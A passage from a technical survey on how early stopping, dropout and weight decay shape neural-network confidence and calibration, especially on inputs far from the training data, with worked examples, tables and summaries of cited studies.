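| 5 | 2.18 | 0.90 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4.57 | 0.99 | 1 − 10⁻²⁰ | 1.0 |
| 5,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 1 − 10⁻⁴⁰ | 0.5 |

For large t, the weight is close to log(2t), so training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to it. Stopping at t = 5 gives a reasonable confidence of 0.90 at the training points and near-certainty at x = 10. We would have to stop at t = 0.23 to lower the confidence at x = 10 to 0.90, but by then the classifier has barely learned to separate its two examples.

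The strongest penalty in the weight-decay table also gave 0.55 and 0.90. With a single weight, every stopping time produces the same classifier as some L2 penalty (t = 5 corresponds to λ = 0.094), so early stopping has the same trade-off.

### Calibration on the training distribution

Early stopping can still bring a classifier's probabilities close to the true ones on inputs like its training data. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved this for a model in which the inputs are Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance Σ, and the label y, which is 1 or −1, has the probability

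Pr(y | x) = 1/(1 + exp(−y x · w*))

for some true weight vector w*. The labels are noisy, so even w* makes mistakes. But the inputs vary in at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, which makes the training set separable with probability 1. Gradient descent that runs for long enough will therefore fit the noise as well.

The paper measures predictions by their logistic risk, which is the expected cross-entropy on a new input. With the right stopping time, the excess risk (the amount above the risk of w*) goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. The calibration error here is the expected squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities. It is at most half the excess risk, so it goes to zero too. Without early stopping, the logistic risk goes to infinity as training continues, and the calibration error stays above a positive constant.

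Early stopping also reduces mistakes. For a broad class of these problems, it needs only polynomially many examples to reach a small excess error rate, while any classifier that fits every training label needs exponentially many. The exponential requirement holds whatever the norm of the weights, so rescaling the fully trained classifier's weights would not remove it.

Finding the right stopping time requires information that a practitioner does not have. In the simpler of the two theorems, training stops at the first step where the training loss falls to the loss of w*, but w* is unknown in practice. Wu and colleagues present their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time rather than as a usable algorithm.

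The guarantee also averages over inputs from the training distribution. If x is a single standard normal variable, a value beyond 10 in either direction has a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻²³, so predictions there could be completely wrong with no noticeable effect on the calibration error. In this model, a calibrated classifier should be confident far from the training data, because the labels follow the logistic formula everywhere. If w* = 1, the true probability of "plus" at x = 10 is 0.99995.

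In *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026) used a different data model, drawing inputs from two Gaussian clusters and flipping each label with a fixed probability. They stopped training once the norm of the weights reached four times that of the best weights, which again requires an oracle. For a range of covariances, they proved that the error rate then approaches its minimum as fast as any method can guarantee.

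If the flip probability is 10%, no label in this model has a true probability above 0.9, however far the input is from the boundary. The stopped classifier's logit is still linear in the input, so its confidence tends to 1 along almost every ray. A classifier can therefore have a nearly optimal error rate and still be badly overconfident on distant inputs.

In practice, stopping rules rely on validation loss. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) split this loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of the predicted probabilities. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, the two errors reached their minima at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest validation loss was a compromise between them.

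The theory explains this using data with two clusters of equal size. A linear classifier on this data has a "confidence level", which is the norm of its weights (weighted by the covariance), and an "expertise level", which depends only on the direction of the weights. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. For example, a classifier with expertise level 2 misclassifies 16% of inputs. If its confidence level is 4, it is overconfident, and halving all its logits calibrates it without changing any labels.

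Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling, and then applying temperature scaling to the network from that epoch. On three image datasets, this generally gave a lower test loss than stopping on the ordinary validation loss, even when both networks received temperature scaling. Their method leaves the confidence level out of the stopping decision and sets it afterwards with one constant, which is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

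### How closely early stopping resembles an L2 penalty

Statisticians have often treated early stopping as a substitute for an L2 penalty, and *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) lists ten papers on the connection since 2007. Wu and colleagues proved a version for any smooth convex loss. Let t be the number of steps times the learning rate, and compare the stopped weights w_t with the weights u that minimise the loss with penalty strength λ = 1/t. Then

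‖w_t − u‖ ≤ ‖w_t‖/√2.

The angle between w_t and u is therefore at most π/4 (45 degrees), and the norm of w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the norm of u. In the two-point example, t = 5 corresponds to λ = 0.2, which gives w_t = 2.18 and u = 1.63, a ratio of 1.34.

Stopped and penalised weights that point 45 degrees apart can give very different predictions away from the data. For example, the bound would allow stopped weights of (2, 0) and penalised weights of (1, 1). On the input (0, 10), the first classifier returns a probability of 0.5 and the second returns 0.99995. On separable data, the distance between the two solutions often shrinks to zero eventually, but Wu and colleagues constructed a dataset of two points on which it grows without limit.

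Least-squares regression allows an exact comparison between early stopping and an L2 penalty. If S is the sum of squared training inputs along a principal direction, gradient flow from zero reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−St) of the fitted weight by time t. An L2 penalty of strength λ gives a fraction S/(S + λ). With t = λ = 1, both fractions are about 1 for S = 100 and about 0.01 for S = 0.01. The fractions are equal when λ = S/(e^(St) − 1), so stopping at time t acts like a penalty that differs between directions and shrinks as training continues. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that estimated such a penalty from an early-stopped regression. Fitting the same data with the estimated penalty reproduced the stopped weights.

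The two methods differ most in directions where the training data never vary, because early stopping leaves the starting weight there unchanged instead of shrinking it. The earlier two-point classifier has a second input that is always zero in training. If training stops at t = 5 and the second weight started at 0.01, the input (1, 1000) gets a logit of 12.2 and the classifier is almost certain of "plus". If the weight started at −0.01, the logit is −7.8 and the classifier is almost certain of "minus". The prediction therefore depends on the arbitrary initial value of the second weight, which the confidence does not reflect.

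### The prediction of a kernel model at time t

A linear logit grows with the input whatever the stopping time. To find out when early stopping does allow a model to keep a default answer, we need a more general model. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a sufficiently wide network trains like a linear function of its weights, with a fixed NTK, Θ. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the prediction at any input x changes at the rate

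df_t(x)/dt = −Σ_i Θ(x, x_i)(f_t(x_i) − y_i).

Applying this equation to the training inputs X shows that their errors at time t are e^(−Kt) times the starting errors, where K is the matrix of kernel values between training points. Substituting those errors back and integrating over time gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − e^(−Kt)) (Y − f_0(X)),

where f_0 is the function before training and Y holds the targets. The stopping time appears only in I − e^(−Kt), which does not involve x. The new input enters only through f_0(x) and Θ(x, X), so these two determine what the model does far away.

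For the earlier example of a squared exponential kernel and one training point (the value 2 at x = 0), the formula becomes

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + exp(−x²/2)(1 − e^(−t))(2 − f_0(0)).

Suppose the starting function is zero. At t = 1, the model predicts 1.26 at x = 0 and 0.01 at x = 3. After full training, it predicts 2 and 0.02 at those points. The prediction far from the training point therefore stays close to the starting function whether or not we stop early.

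A ReLU network has a very different kernel. Without biases, doubling an input x doubles Θ(x, x_i), and so doubles the change that training has made to the prediction at x. This holds at every stopping time, so stopping early can alter the slope but cannot return the function to its initial values far from the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer approach a straight line along every ray from the origin. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variance in predictions outside the training range.

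Smoother activation functions do not necessarily help. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports measurements of a GELU network whose output diverged on both sides, even though the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, is nearly flat on one side. Ziomek and colleagues proved that layer normalisation bounds the kernel, but a bounded kernel need not shrink to zero, so the prediction can level off at a new value instead of returning to f_0.

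For cross-entropy, the linearised model has no such closed formula, but its logits still have the form f_0(x) + Σ_i c_i(t)Θ(x, x_i), where the coefficients c_i(t) depend on the stopping time. If the kernel is squared exponential and the logits start at zero, the class probabilities would therefore become equal far from the data, as they do in an RBF network. A trainable bias adds a constant to the kernel, so the logits far from the data instead approach a learned constant, which need not match the optimal constant solution (OCS).

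An ordinary network, however, starts as a random function rather than zero, so returning to its starting function would give an arbitrary guess. In a ReLU network, that function, too, grows with the input.

### Early stopping as approximate inference

Random starting functions do carry information about ignorance when we consider many training runs together. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference*, proposed drawing the starting weights from the prior and training for N steps on the likelihood alone. The resulting weights are one draw from a distribution q_N, which they treat as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior. Variational inference means choosing such an approximation by maximising a lower bound on the log probability of the data,

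E_q[log p(θ, data)] + entropy of q.

Training tends to raise the first term, because the weights fit better, and lower the second, the entropy, because runs from different starting points converge. The best stopping time balances the two. A step with learning rate α changes the entropy by the average of log|det(I − αH)|, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so a single run is enough to estimate the bound.

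In a regression on Boston house prices, the estimated bound peaked at about the same iteration as performance on held-out data. It was less reliable for choosing a network's size. On MNIST, the bound was highest with 30 hidden units, but the test likelihood was highest with 300.

The kernel model shows this idea at its best. If each run starts from a function drawn from the Gaussian process with the squared exponential kernel, the variance across runs at time t is

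1 − exp(−x²)(1 − e^(−2t)).

At t = 1, this variance is 0.14 at the training point and 1.00 at a distance of 3, the same as under the prior. As t grows, it approaches the exact posterior variance. Lee and colleagues found that wide networks match their posterior in this way if gradient descent trains only the last layer. If gradient descent trains all the layers, the runs still follow a Gaussian process, but in general that process is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

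A single run is one draw from this distribution. At a distance of 3, its output is close to its own f_0(3) and doesn't show that other runs would have given different values.

The classifier with an unused second input shows how the average over runs can differ from a single run. The first weight starts at zero, the second is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and training stops at t = 5. No training example affects the second weight, so across runs it keeps its prior distribution, which is also its exact posterior. On the input (1, 1000), the average probability of "plus" is 0.50, as an ignorance prior would suggest, but 99.6% of the individual runs are more than 99% confident in one class or the other.

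Even the average over runs becomes confident in directions that the data do inform. In the one-input example, runs that start at weights of −1, 0 and 1 reach 2.00, 2.18 and 2.42 by t = 5, so all three give "plus" a probability of almost 1 at x = 10. If starting weights instead come from a standard normal distribution and we stop at t = 0.7, about 20% of the runs still have a negative weight and so misclassify both training points. These runs are the only reason the average probability of "plus" at very large inputs is 0.80 rather than close to 1.

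Maclaurin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Gradient descent is not designed to match the posterior, and in their illustration q_N collapses early onto a small part of it. They claim only that the intermediate distributions are better than the single points left after training converges.

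## Theory of dropout: as a training penalty and as a source of predictive variance

Dropout can affect a trained network's confidence through the weights learned in training. This is its only effect if dropout is turned off at prediction time. MC dropout leaves it on, so predictions vary across passes, and their spread is another possible sign of uncertainty.

### The penalty that dropout amounts to

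Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, worked out what dropout does to logistic regression. Let the logit be z = Σ_j w_j x_j. For a label y of 1 or 0, the cross-entropy is A(z) − yz, where A(z) = log(1 + e^z). Dropout on the inputs replaces z with a noisy logit z̃ whose average over masks is still z. The term yz therefore keeps its average, and the expected loss becomes

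A(z) − yz + (E[A(z̃)] − A(z)).

The bracket is the penalty. It is never negative, because A is convex, and it does not depend on the label. A second-order Taylor expansion around z turns it into ½A″(z)Var(z̃). Here A″(z) = p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of class 1. If each input is dropped with probability δ, the variance is δ/(1 − δ) times Σ_j w_j²x_j². Over all training examples i, the penalty is therefore approximately

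½ · δ/(1 − δ) · Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) Σ_j w_j² x_ij².

This resembles an L2 penalty in which the data set a separate strength for each weight, but it also depends on the factor p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 to about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. Wager and colleagues point out that training can therefore lower the penalty either by shrinking the weights or by making the predictions more confident.

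The table compares the penalties for a single training example with one input, x = 1, and δ = 0.5.

| Weight | Confidence | L2 penalty, λ = 1 | Dropout penalty, approximate | Dropout penalty, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.097 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.210 | 0.229 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 12.5 | 0.083 | 0.340 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 50 | 0.002 | 0.347 |

The approximation is too low for very confident predictions, as Wager and colleagues also found. The exact penalty levels off at ½ log 2 instead of falling again, because half the masks remove the only input, and the loss is then log 2 whatever the weight. Once the weight exceeds about 5, increasing it further adds almost nothing to the penalty.

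Dropout therefore cannot stop the weight from growing in the two-point example, which has a negative example at −1 and a positive one at 1. The expected loss per example is ½ log 2 + ½ log(1 + e^(−2w)), which always falls as w increases. Gradient flow from w = 0 gives e^(2w) + 2w = 4t + 1. At t = 5 the weight is 1.45, compared with 2.18 without dropout, and for large t it grows about half as fast as it would without dropout. The confidence at t = 5 is 0.81 at the training points and within a millionth of 1 at x = 10.

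Dropout limits the weights when the inputs disagree. Suppose that two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the logit of a "plus" example. A mask that keeps only the second input produces a mistake, and scaling up both weights increases the loss from this mistake. If every contribution supports the correct label, no mask can produce a mistake, and dropout does not stop the weights from growing. Training with dropout therefore discourages conflicting evidence on the training examples but does not discourage high confidence itself.

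### Rare inputs, absent inputs and deeper networks

The penalty on w_j includes the factor x_ij², so examples in which input j is zero add nothing to it. This lets a rare but informative input keep a large weight. Wager and colleagues simulated the case with 50 informative inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 uninformative ones that were always active. On test examples with an informative input active, logistic regression with dropout was 73% accurate, compared with 66% for an L2 penalty. The drawback for unfamiliar inputs is that these large weights could add up to an extreme logit when a document contains many rare words.

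If an input is zero in every training example, dropout does not penalize its weight, and the weight stays at its random starting value, as it does with early stopping.

*Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) proves a guarantee for data that differ from the training set, but only for distributions produced by multiplying the training inputs by random factors. Multiplication cannot make an input nonzero if it was always zero in training, or turn a photograph into a sketch. The guarantee also concerns the loss, which can be low for a confident prediction if it is correct, so it does not require the network to be uncertain.

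In deep networks, dropout does more than add a penalty. In *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020) used controlled experiments to separate an explicit effect from an implicit one. The explicit effect is the change in the expected loss, as in logistic regression. The implicit effect comes from the randomness of individual training steps and resembles the effect of small batches in SGD. They expressed both effects in terms of derivatives of the model and the loss, and found that these formulas could replace dropout in practice. An experiment that compares networks with and without dropout therefore varies both the penalty and the optimisation noise.

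### The Bayesian argument for keeping the masks on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that a network trained with dropout already contains an approximate posterior, which can be sampled by leaving the dropout masks on at prediction time. They start with a deep Gaussian process, a stack of Gaussian processes in which each layer feeds the next, and approximate it by a network with finitely many units and random weights ω. The prior on the weights is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where a larger length-scale l means smoother functions. In regression, the targets have Gaussian noise with variance 1/τ.

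The exact posterior over ω is intractable, so a distribution q from a simpler family approximates it. A weight matrix drawn from q is a copy of a matrix M with each column set to zero with probability δ. Setting a column to zero drops the unit that feeds it. Only the entries of M have to be learned, and every network drawn from q is a thinned copy of the same network.

Fitting q means minimising its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the posterior, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Up to a constant, this divergence equals

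−E_q[log p(targets | inputs, ω)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is a sum over training examples, and one random mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of it. This estimate is the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term is approximately (1 − δ)l²/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, with a similar term for the biases. Dividing everything by τN, where N is the number of examples, gives the average loss plus an L2 penalty with coefficient

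λ = (1 − δ)l² / (2τN).

Training with dropout and an L2 penalty already minimises the objective, so the training code doesn't need to change. MC dropout then approximates the posterior predictive distribution by averaging many passes with random dropout masks. In regression, the predictive variance is the variance across those passes plus the noise variance 1/τ.

The second term, the KL divergence, is the weak step. q puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, to which a continuous prior or posterior gives zero probability, so the true divergence is infinite. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) therefore call the objective ill-defined in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, had earlier proposed avoiding this by restricting the prior to numbers that a computer can represent. The divergence is then finite, and its gradients with respect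 to the weights and the dropout rate are unchanged. This makes the procedure consistent, but it doesn't show that thinned copies of one network resemble the posterior.

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) gives another Bayesian reading, in which the noise is part of the prior. The prior becomes a mixture of Gaussians of different widths, with one shared width for all the weights of a unit, and dropout training maximises a lower bound on a MAP objective. Under this reading, training still returns a point estimate of the weights, so there is no reason to interpret the spread of predictions across dropout masks as posterior uncertainty.

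### How the spread behaves as inputs grow

Gal and Ghahramani tested extrapolation on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, using networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units. Far beyond the data, the five-layer ReLU network with its dropout masks off predicted a value near zero and gave no indication of uncertainty. With the masks on, the average prediction was no better, but the spread of predictions grew with distance. In a network with tanh units, which level off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded. *Uncertainty Quality*, another chapter of the thesis, reports the same contrast on a second dataset, where networks with sigmoid units also showed no growth in uncertainty.

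The growth of the predictive variance therefore depends on the activation function. With ReLU units, dropout randomly multiplies each activation by 0 or a constant, so the spread of the output scales with the activations, which grow with the input. In a classifier, though, the average logit grows at the same rate, so whether the prediction becomes uncertain depends on how far the units' contributions to the logit have the same sign.

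A simple example is a last layer that adds up ten contributions of equal size s, six for "plus" and four against. Dropout keeps each contribution with probability 0.5 and doubles the ones it keeps. Far from the training data in a ReLU network, scaling up the input scales up s. Without dropout masks, the logit is 2s, so the confidence tends to 1, in line with the far-field theorem. With masks and a very large s, each pass gives a probability near 1 to whichever class has more surviving contributions. "Plus" has more in 638 of the 1,024 equally likely masks, and the two classes tie in another 210, where the probability is 0.5. The average probability of "plus" therefore tends to (638 + 105)/1,024, or 0.73.

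| Size s | Six against four, masks off | Six against four, averaged | All ten agree, masks off | All ten agree, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.993 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.99995 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.73 | 1 − 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.9995 |

Averaging predictions over dropout masks can change which inputs get the highest confidence, whereas dividing all the logits by a constant cannot. Suppose a familiar input makes ten positive contributions of 0.5 to the logit, while a distant input makes six positive and four negative contributions, each of size 5. The distant input gets the higher confidence with dropout turned off (0.99995 against 0.993), but the lower confidence when predictions are averaged over masks (0.73 against 0.980).

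However, the low value comes from the split, not the distance. In the six-to-four case, the averaged confidence still rises as the input grows, then levels off at 0.73 instead of falling back towards 0.5. If all ten contributions agree, it rises to 0.9995, short of 1 only because one mask in 1,024 removes all of them. MC dropout therefore helps with unfamiliar inputs if they happen to divide the units. The training penalty encourages agreement on the training examples but does not encourage disagreement elsewhere.

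Gal and Ghahramani illustrate such a division with images. They took a network trained on MNIST and rotated a handwritten 1 step by step, running 100 masked passes at each of 12 angles. The predicted class changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. Where it was 5, the probabilities from individual passes could be spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1, even though a single pass could be nearly certain. This example uses one digit and one network, so it shows that the mechanism can work on a shifted input, but not how often it does.

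### Whether the spread measures a lack of data

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, and it should be largest where there are none. Linear regression provides a check, because *Deep Insights* derives the dropout solution in closed form. If each weight is m_j or 0 with equal probability, and the prior is standard normal, then

m = (½XᵀX + ½diag(XᵀX) + I)⁻¹XᵀY.

In the earlier regression, every training example has the input (1, 0) and the target 2. With n examples, the formula gives m₁ = 2n/(n + 1) and m₂ = 0. The variance of the prediction, excluding the noise in the targets, is as follows.

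| Number of examples | Exact posterior, at (1, 0) | Exact posterior, at (1, 3) | Dropout, at (1, 0) | Dropout, at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.10 | 9.10 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Here, dropout's variance grows slightly with more data, when it should shrink tenfold. Dropout also adds no variance at (1, 3), even though the prediction there depends on a weight that none of the training examples inform. The prior has pulled that weight to zero, so masking it has no effect.

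Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general form of the first failure. If the dropout rate and the regulariser are fixed and the loss is an average over the data, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the trained dropout distribution unchanged. They concede that the case is somewhat contrived. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, note that a fixed prior would require the L2 coefficient to shrink as data accumulate. The regression example has a fixed prior, so its coefficient does shrink, but the variance still does not fall.

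The main reply is to learn the dropout rate as well. *Deep Insights* proves that in linear regression the best rate goes to zero as the data grow, so the approximate posterior does collapse to a point. An entropy term in the training objective pulls the rate towards 0.5, but its strength falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of training points. *Concrete Dropout* (2017) makes the idea practical by replacing the zero-or-one masks with a smooth approximation, so that gradient descent can tune the rate. Osband and colleagues answer that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but with no guarantee of how fast it improves or how close it gets to exact inference. The objective also does not reliably identify the rate that predicts best. In one set of experiments in *Deep Insights*, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the objective, although the network predicted held-out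 data better without dropout.

Learning the dropout rate addresses only the first failure. In the regression example, m₂ is zero for any dropout rate below 1, so the prediction at (1, 3) is never more uncertain than the prediction at (1, 0). A learned rate sets the overall level of variance, much as temperature scaling sets that of confidence.

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (2025) defends test-time dropout by replacing the Bayesian reading with an implicit bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by refitting a model to many resampled versions of its data. Removing units is supposed to act like removing some of the training knowledge, which would explain why higher dropout rates give more variance. The paper acknowledges that masking a finished network does not reproduce training on different subsets, and that bootstrap theory does not justify rescaling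 the kept units. The duplication result also counts against this reading, since refitting to resampled data normally gives more stable answers as the dataset grows.

### Gaps between clusters of data

A network with one hidden layer has a further limitation, which no choice of dropout rate, prior or optimiser can remove. Foong and colleagues consider ReLU networks in which dropout acts on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The output is Σ_i w_i max(0, a_i(x)) + b, where each a_i is a fixed affine function of x and only the output weights w_i are random. Since the masks are independent, the variance is

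Var f(x) = Σ_i Var(w_i) max(0, a_i(x))² + Var(b).

Each squared term is zero on one side and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so the variance anywhere between two points is at most the larger of the variances at those points. If the variance is low at clusters around −3 and 3, it must also be low at 0. The variance can still grow outside the data, so a plot of the extrapolation can look sensible and readers can miss the low variance between the clusters.

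The exact posterior of the same kind of network does not have this defect. Foong and colleagues fitted two separate clusters of data in a plane using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way of sampling from a posterior, and the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks. Both gave clearly more uncertain predictions midway between the clusters than at them, whereas MC dropout's predictions were equally confident in both places.

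In principle, depth removes the restriction, because a dropout network with two hidden layers can come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance on a bounded region. One part of the second layer can carry the mean while another carries the square root of the desired variance and feeds a random output weight with mean zero. But training has to find such a solution, and in tests with up to four hidden layers, the standard deviation in the gap between the clusters was often about ten times smaller than that of the reference Gaussian process. Adding layers did not help. When Foong and colleagues started from weights that already showed the right uncertainty in the gap, further training on the variational objective removed it, so the objective is part of the cause.

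*Uncertainty Quality* reports a better result, in which a five-layer ReLU network became more uncertain over missing stretches of a solar irradiance record but considerably underestimated the uncertainty.

Foong and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by using the variance to choose which examples to label in a ship-propulsion dataset with 14 inputs. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest variance. Compared with random choices, this reduced the test error from 0.12 to 0.04 for the Gaussian process corresponding to one hidden layer. For dropout, it raised the error from 0.22 to 0.69 with one hidden layer and lowered it slightly, from 0.43 to 0.38, with three. The dropout networks missed many clusters because their variance stayed high in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, as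 one would expect from the duplication result.

### Very wide networks

In the ten-unit example, the averaged confidence stayed low because a random mask could easily reverse a six-to-four majority. This is much less likely in a wider layer. With 60 contributions for "plus" and 40 against, the averaged confidence at large scale tends to 0.98 instead of 0.73. With 600 against 400, it is within a billionth of 1. In all three cases 40% of the units contribute against "plus", but in a wider layer the random variation between masks is smaller relative to the majority.

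Ziyin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Stochastic Neural Networks with Infinite Width are Deterministic* that, for regression, the variance of a masked network on the training points goes to zero at the global minimum of the loss as the width goes to infinity. The expected squared error of a masked network is its squared bias plus its variance, so minimizing the loss favors low variance. Averaging k copies of each unit, which is possible in a wide enough network, divides the variance by k without changing the mean.

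The theorem covers only squared error and training points, and a training run may not reach the global minimum. But in the experiments, the variance on new test inputs fell along with the variance on the training set. The data had 20 inputs and noisy cubic targets, and the variance decreased roughly as the width to the power −0.7. The test inputs came from the training distribution, so the experiments did not test OOD inputs.

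Ziyin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a weight decay of 0.0005, because the Bayesian account treats the L2 penalty as the prior that keeps the predictions from becoming deterministic. The variance still fell towards zero. By contrast, *Deep Insights* recommends larger models for better uncertainty estimates, provided that the dropout rate rises with size. But for a fixed set of contributions, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 multiplies the variance by nine, and using nine times as many copies of each unit would cancel that increase. Under the exact posterior, the variance away from the data does not vanish, because a very wide Bayesian network approaches a Gaussian process.

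## Experiments that vary the regulariser and measure confidence on unfamiliar inputs

Theory suggests that weight decay, dropout and early stopping mostly set the overall level of a network's confidence, and experiments largely support this. Weight decay lowers confidence on ordinary test data, which makes an overconfident classifier better calibrated. But stronger regularisation does not reliably make confidence better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In the one experiment below that varied all three regularisers, whether regularisation improved or worsened this separation depended on the network.

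### Uniform and selective falls in confidence

A regulariser can lower a network's confidence uniformly, by shrinking its logits by about the same factor on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, or selectively, by shrinking them more on the unfamiliar ones. Only a selective fall would suggest that the regulariser makes confidence reflect the network's lack of knowledge, and the usual measure of calibration cannot show whether a fall is selective.

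That measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers group test predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. They normally do this on familiar data. For OOD detection they use the AUROC, which is the probability that a random familiar input gets a higher score than a random OOD input (50% is chance and 100% is perfect). FPR95, another detection measure, is the percentage of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better.

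Suppose a two-class network labels 80% of familiar inputs correctly. The gap between its two logits is 6, 5, 4 and 2 on four typical familiar inputs, and 5.5, 3, 1 and 0.5 on four unfamiliar ones.

| Change to the logit gaps | Average confidence, familiar | Average confidence, unfamiliar | Distance from 80% accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 75% |
| All divided by 3 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 75% |
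| Familiar divided by 3, unfamiliar by 12 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 100% |

The uniform fall in the second row nearly removes the overconfidence. It does nothing for detection, because the familiar input still has the larger gap in the same 12 of the 16 possible pairs. The selective fall in the third row gives the same calibration on familiar inputs and perfect detection. Someone who saw only the calibration results could not tell the two apart. (With more than two classes, dividing all the logits by a constant can reorder some inputs, because confidence then depends on several gaps at once.)

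In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured both kinds of fall in real networks. They trained a wide residual network (a convolutional network with shortcuts around its layers) on CIFAR-10 with three different losses: ordinary cross-entropy, cross-entropy plus a penalty on the length of the logit vector, and LogitNorm. LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length and a constant before computing the cross-entropy, so the network cannot lower its loss by making the vector longer. In the table, the OOD lengths are for SVHN, and the detection scores are averages over six OOD datasets.

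| Training loss | Logit length, CIFAR-10 | Logit length, SVHN | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 91.55% | 49.52% |
| With logit penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 73.27% | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 96.91% | 15.65% |

The penalty shortened the logits by almost the same proportion on familiar images (to 15% of their former length) and OOD images (to 16%). Detection got worse instead of staying the same, so the penalty must also have changed the order of the inputs. Wei and colleagues mention that a strong penalty made the networks hard to train. LogitNorm shortened the logits more on OOD images (to 4%) than on familiar ones (to 12%), and detection improved greatly.

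Before temperature scaling, LogitNorm also made calibration much worse. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 was 67%, compared with 3% for cross-entropy, because the network was right about 95% of the time but gave very low confidence. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.41% for LogitNorm and 0.66% for cross-entropy. A single constant could therefore correct either network's calibration, but the large difference in detecting unfamiliar inputs came from training.

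These results show that a regulariser can make a network far less confident on OOD inputs while making its confidence less useful for telling which inputs are OOD. The logit penalty acts on outputs rather than weights, so the effect of weight decay has to be tested separately.

### Weight decay

The best-known experiment on weight decay and confidence is now mainly of historical interest. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer residual network with varying amounts of weight decay. The only other regularisers were batch normalisation and data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Accuracy was highest with an intermediate amount of decay, but the expected calibration error (ECE) kept falling well beyond that amount. The ECE rose slightly at the strongest settings, perhaps because so much decay interfered with optimisation.

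A uniform fall in confidence would produce this result in an overconfident network. The calibration measurements were made on familiar test images, so they cannot show whether confidence fell further on OOD images. The cause is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues explicitly do not claim causality, and weight decay also changes the effective learning rate in a network with batch normalisation. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) reports that networks with large weights tended to be less well calibrated, which supports the general association.

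Guo and colleagues suggested that larger networks and less weight decay had helped to make modern classifiers overconfident. But Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image classifiers were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions. Their calibration also deteriorated less under distribution shift than that of earlier generations. Model size and the amount of pretraining did not fully explain the differences, and the researchers concluded that architecture was a major influence. A result about weight decay in a 2017 network may therefore be a poor guide to current networks.

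Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer*, traced weight decay's effect on confidence to the last layer of graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. They tend to be underconfident, so the practical aim was to raise their confidence.

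Their argument makes the likeness between final-layer decay and temperature scaling exact. In a single training step with learning rate η and final-layer decay λ, decay acts like temperature scaling by the constant

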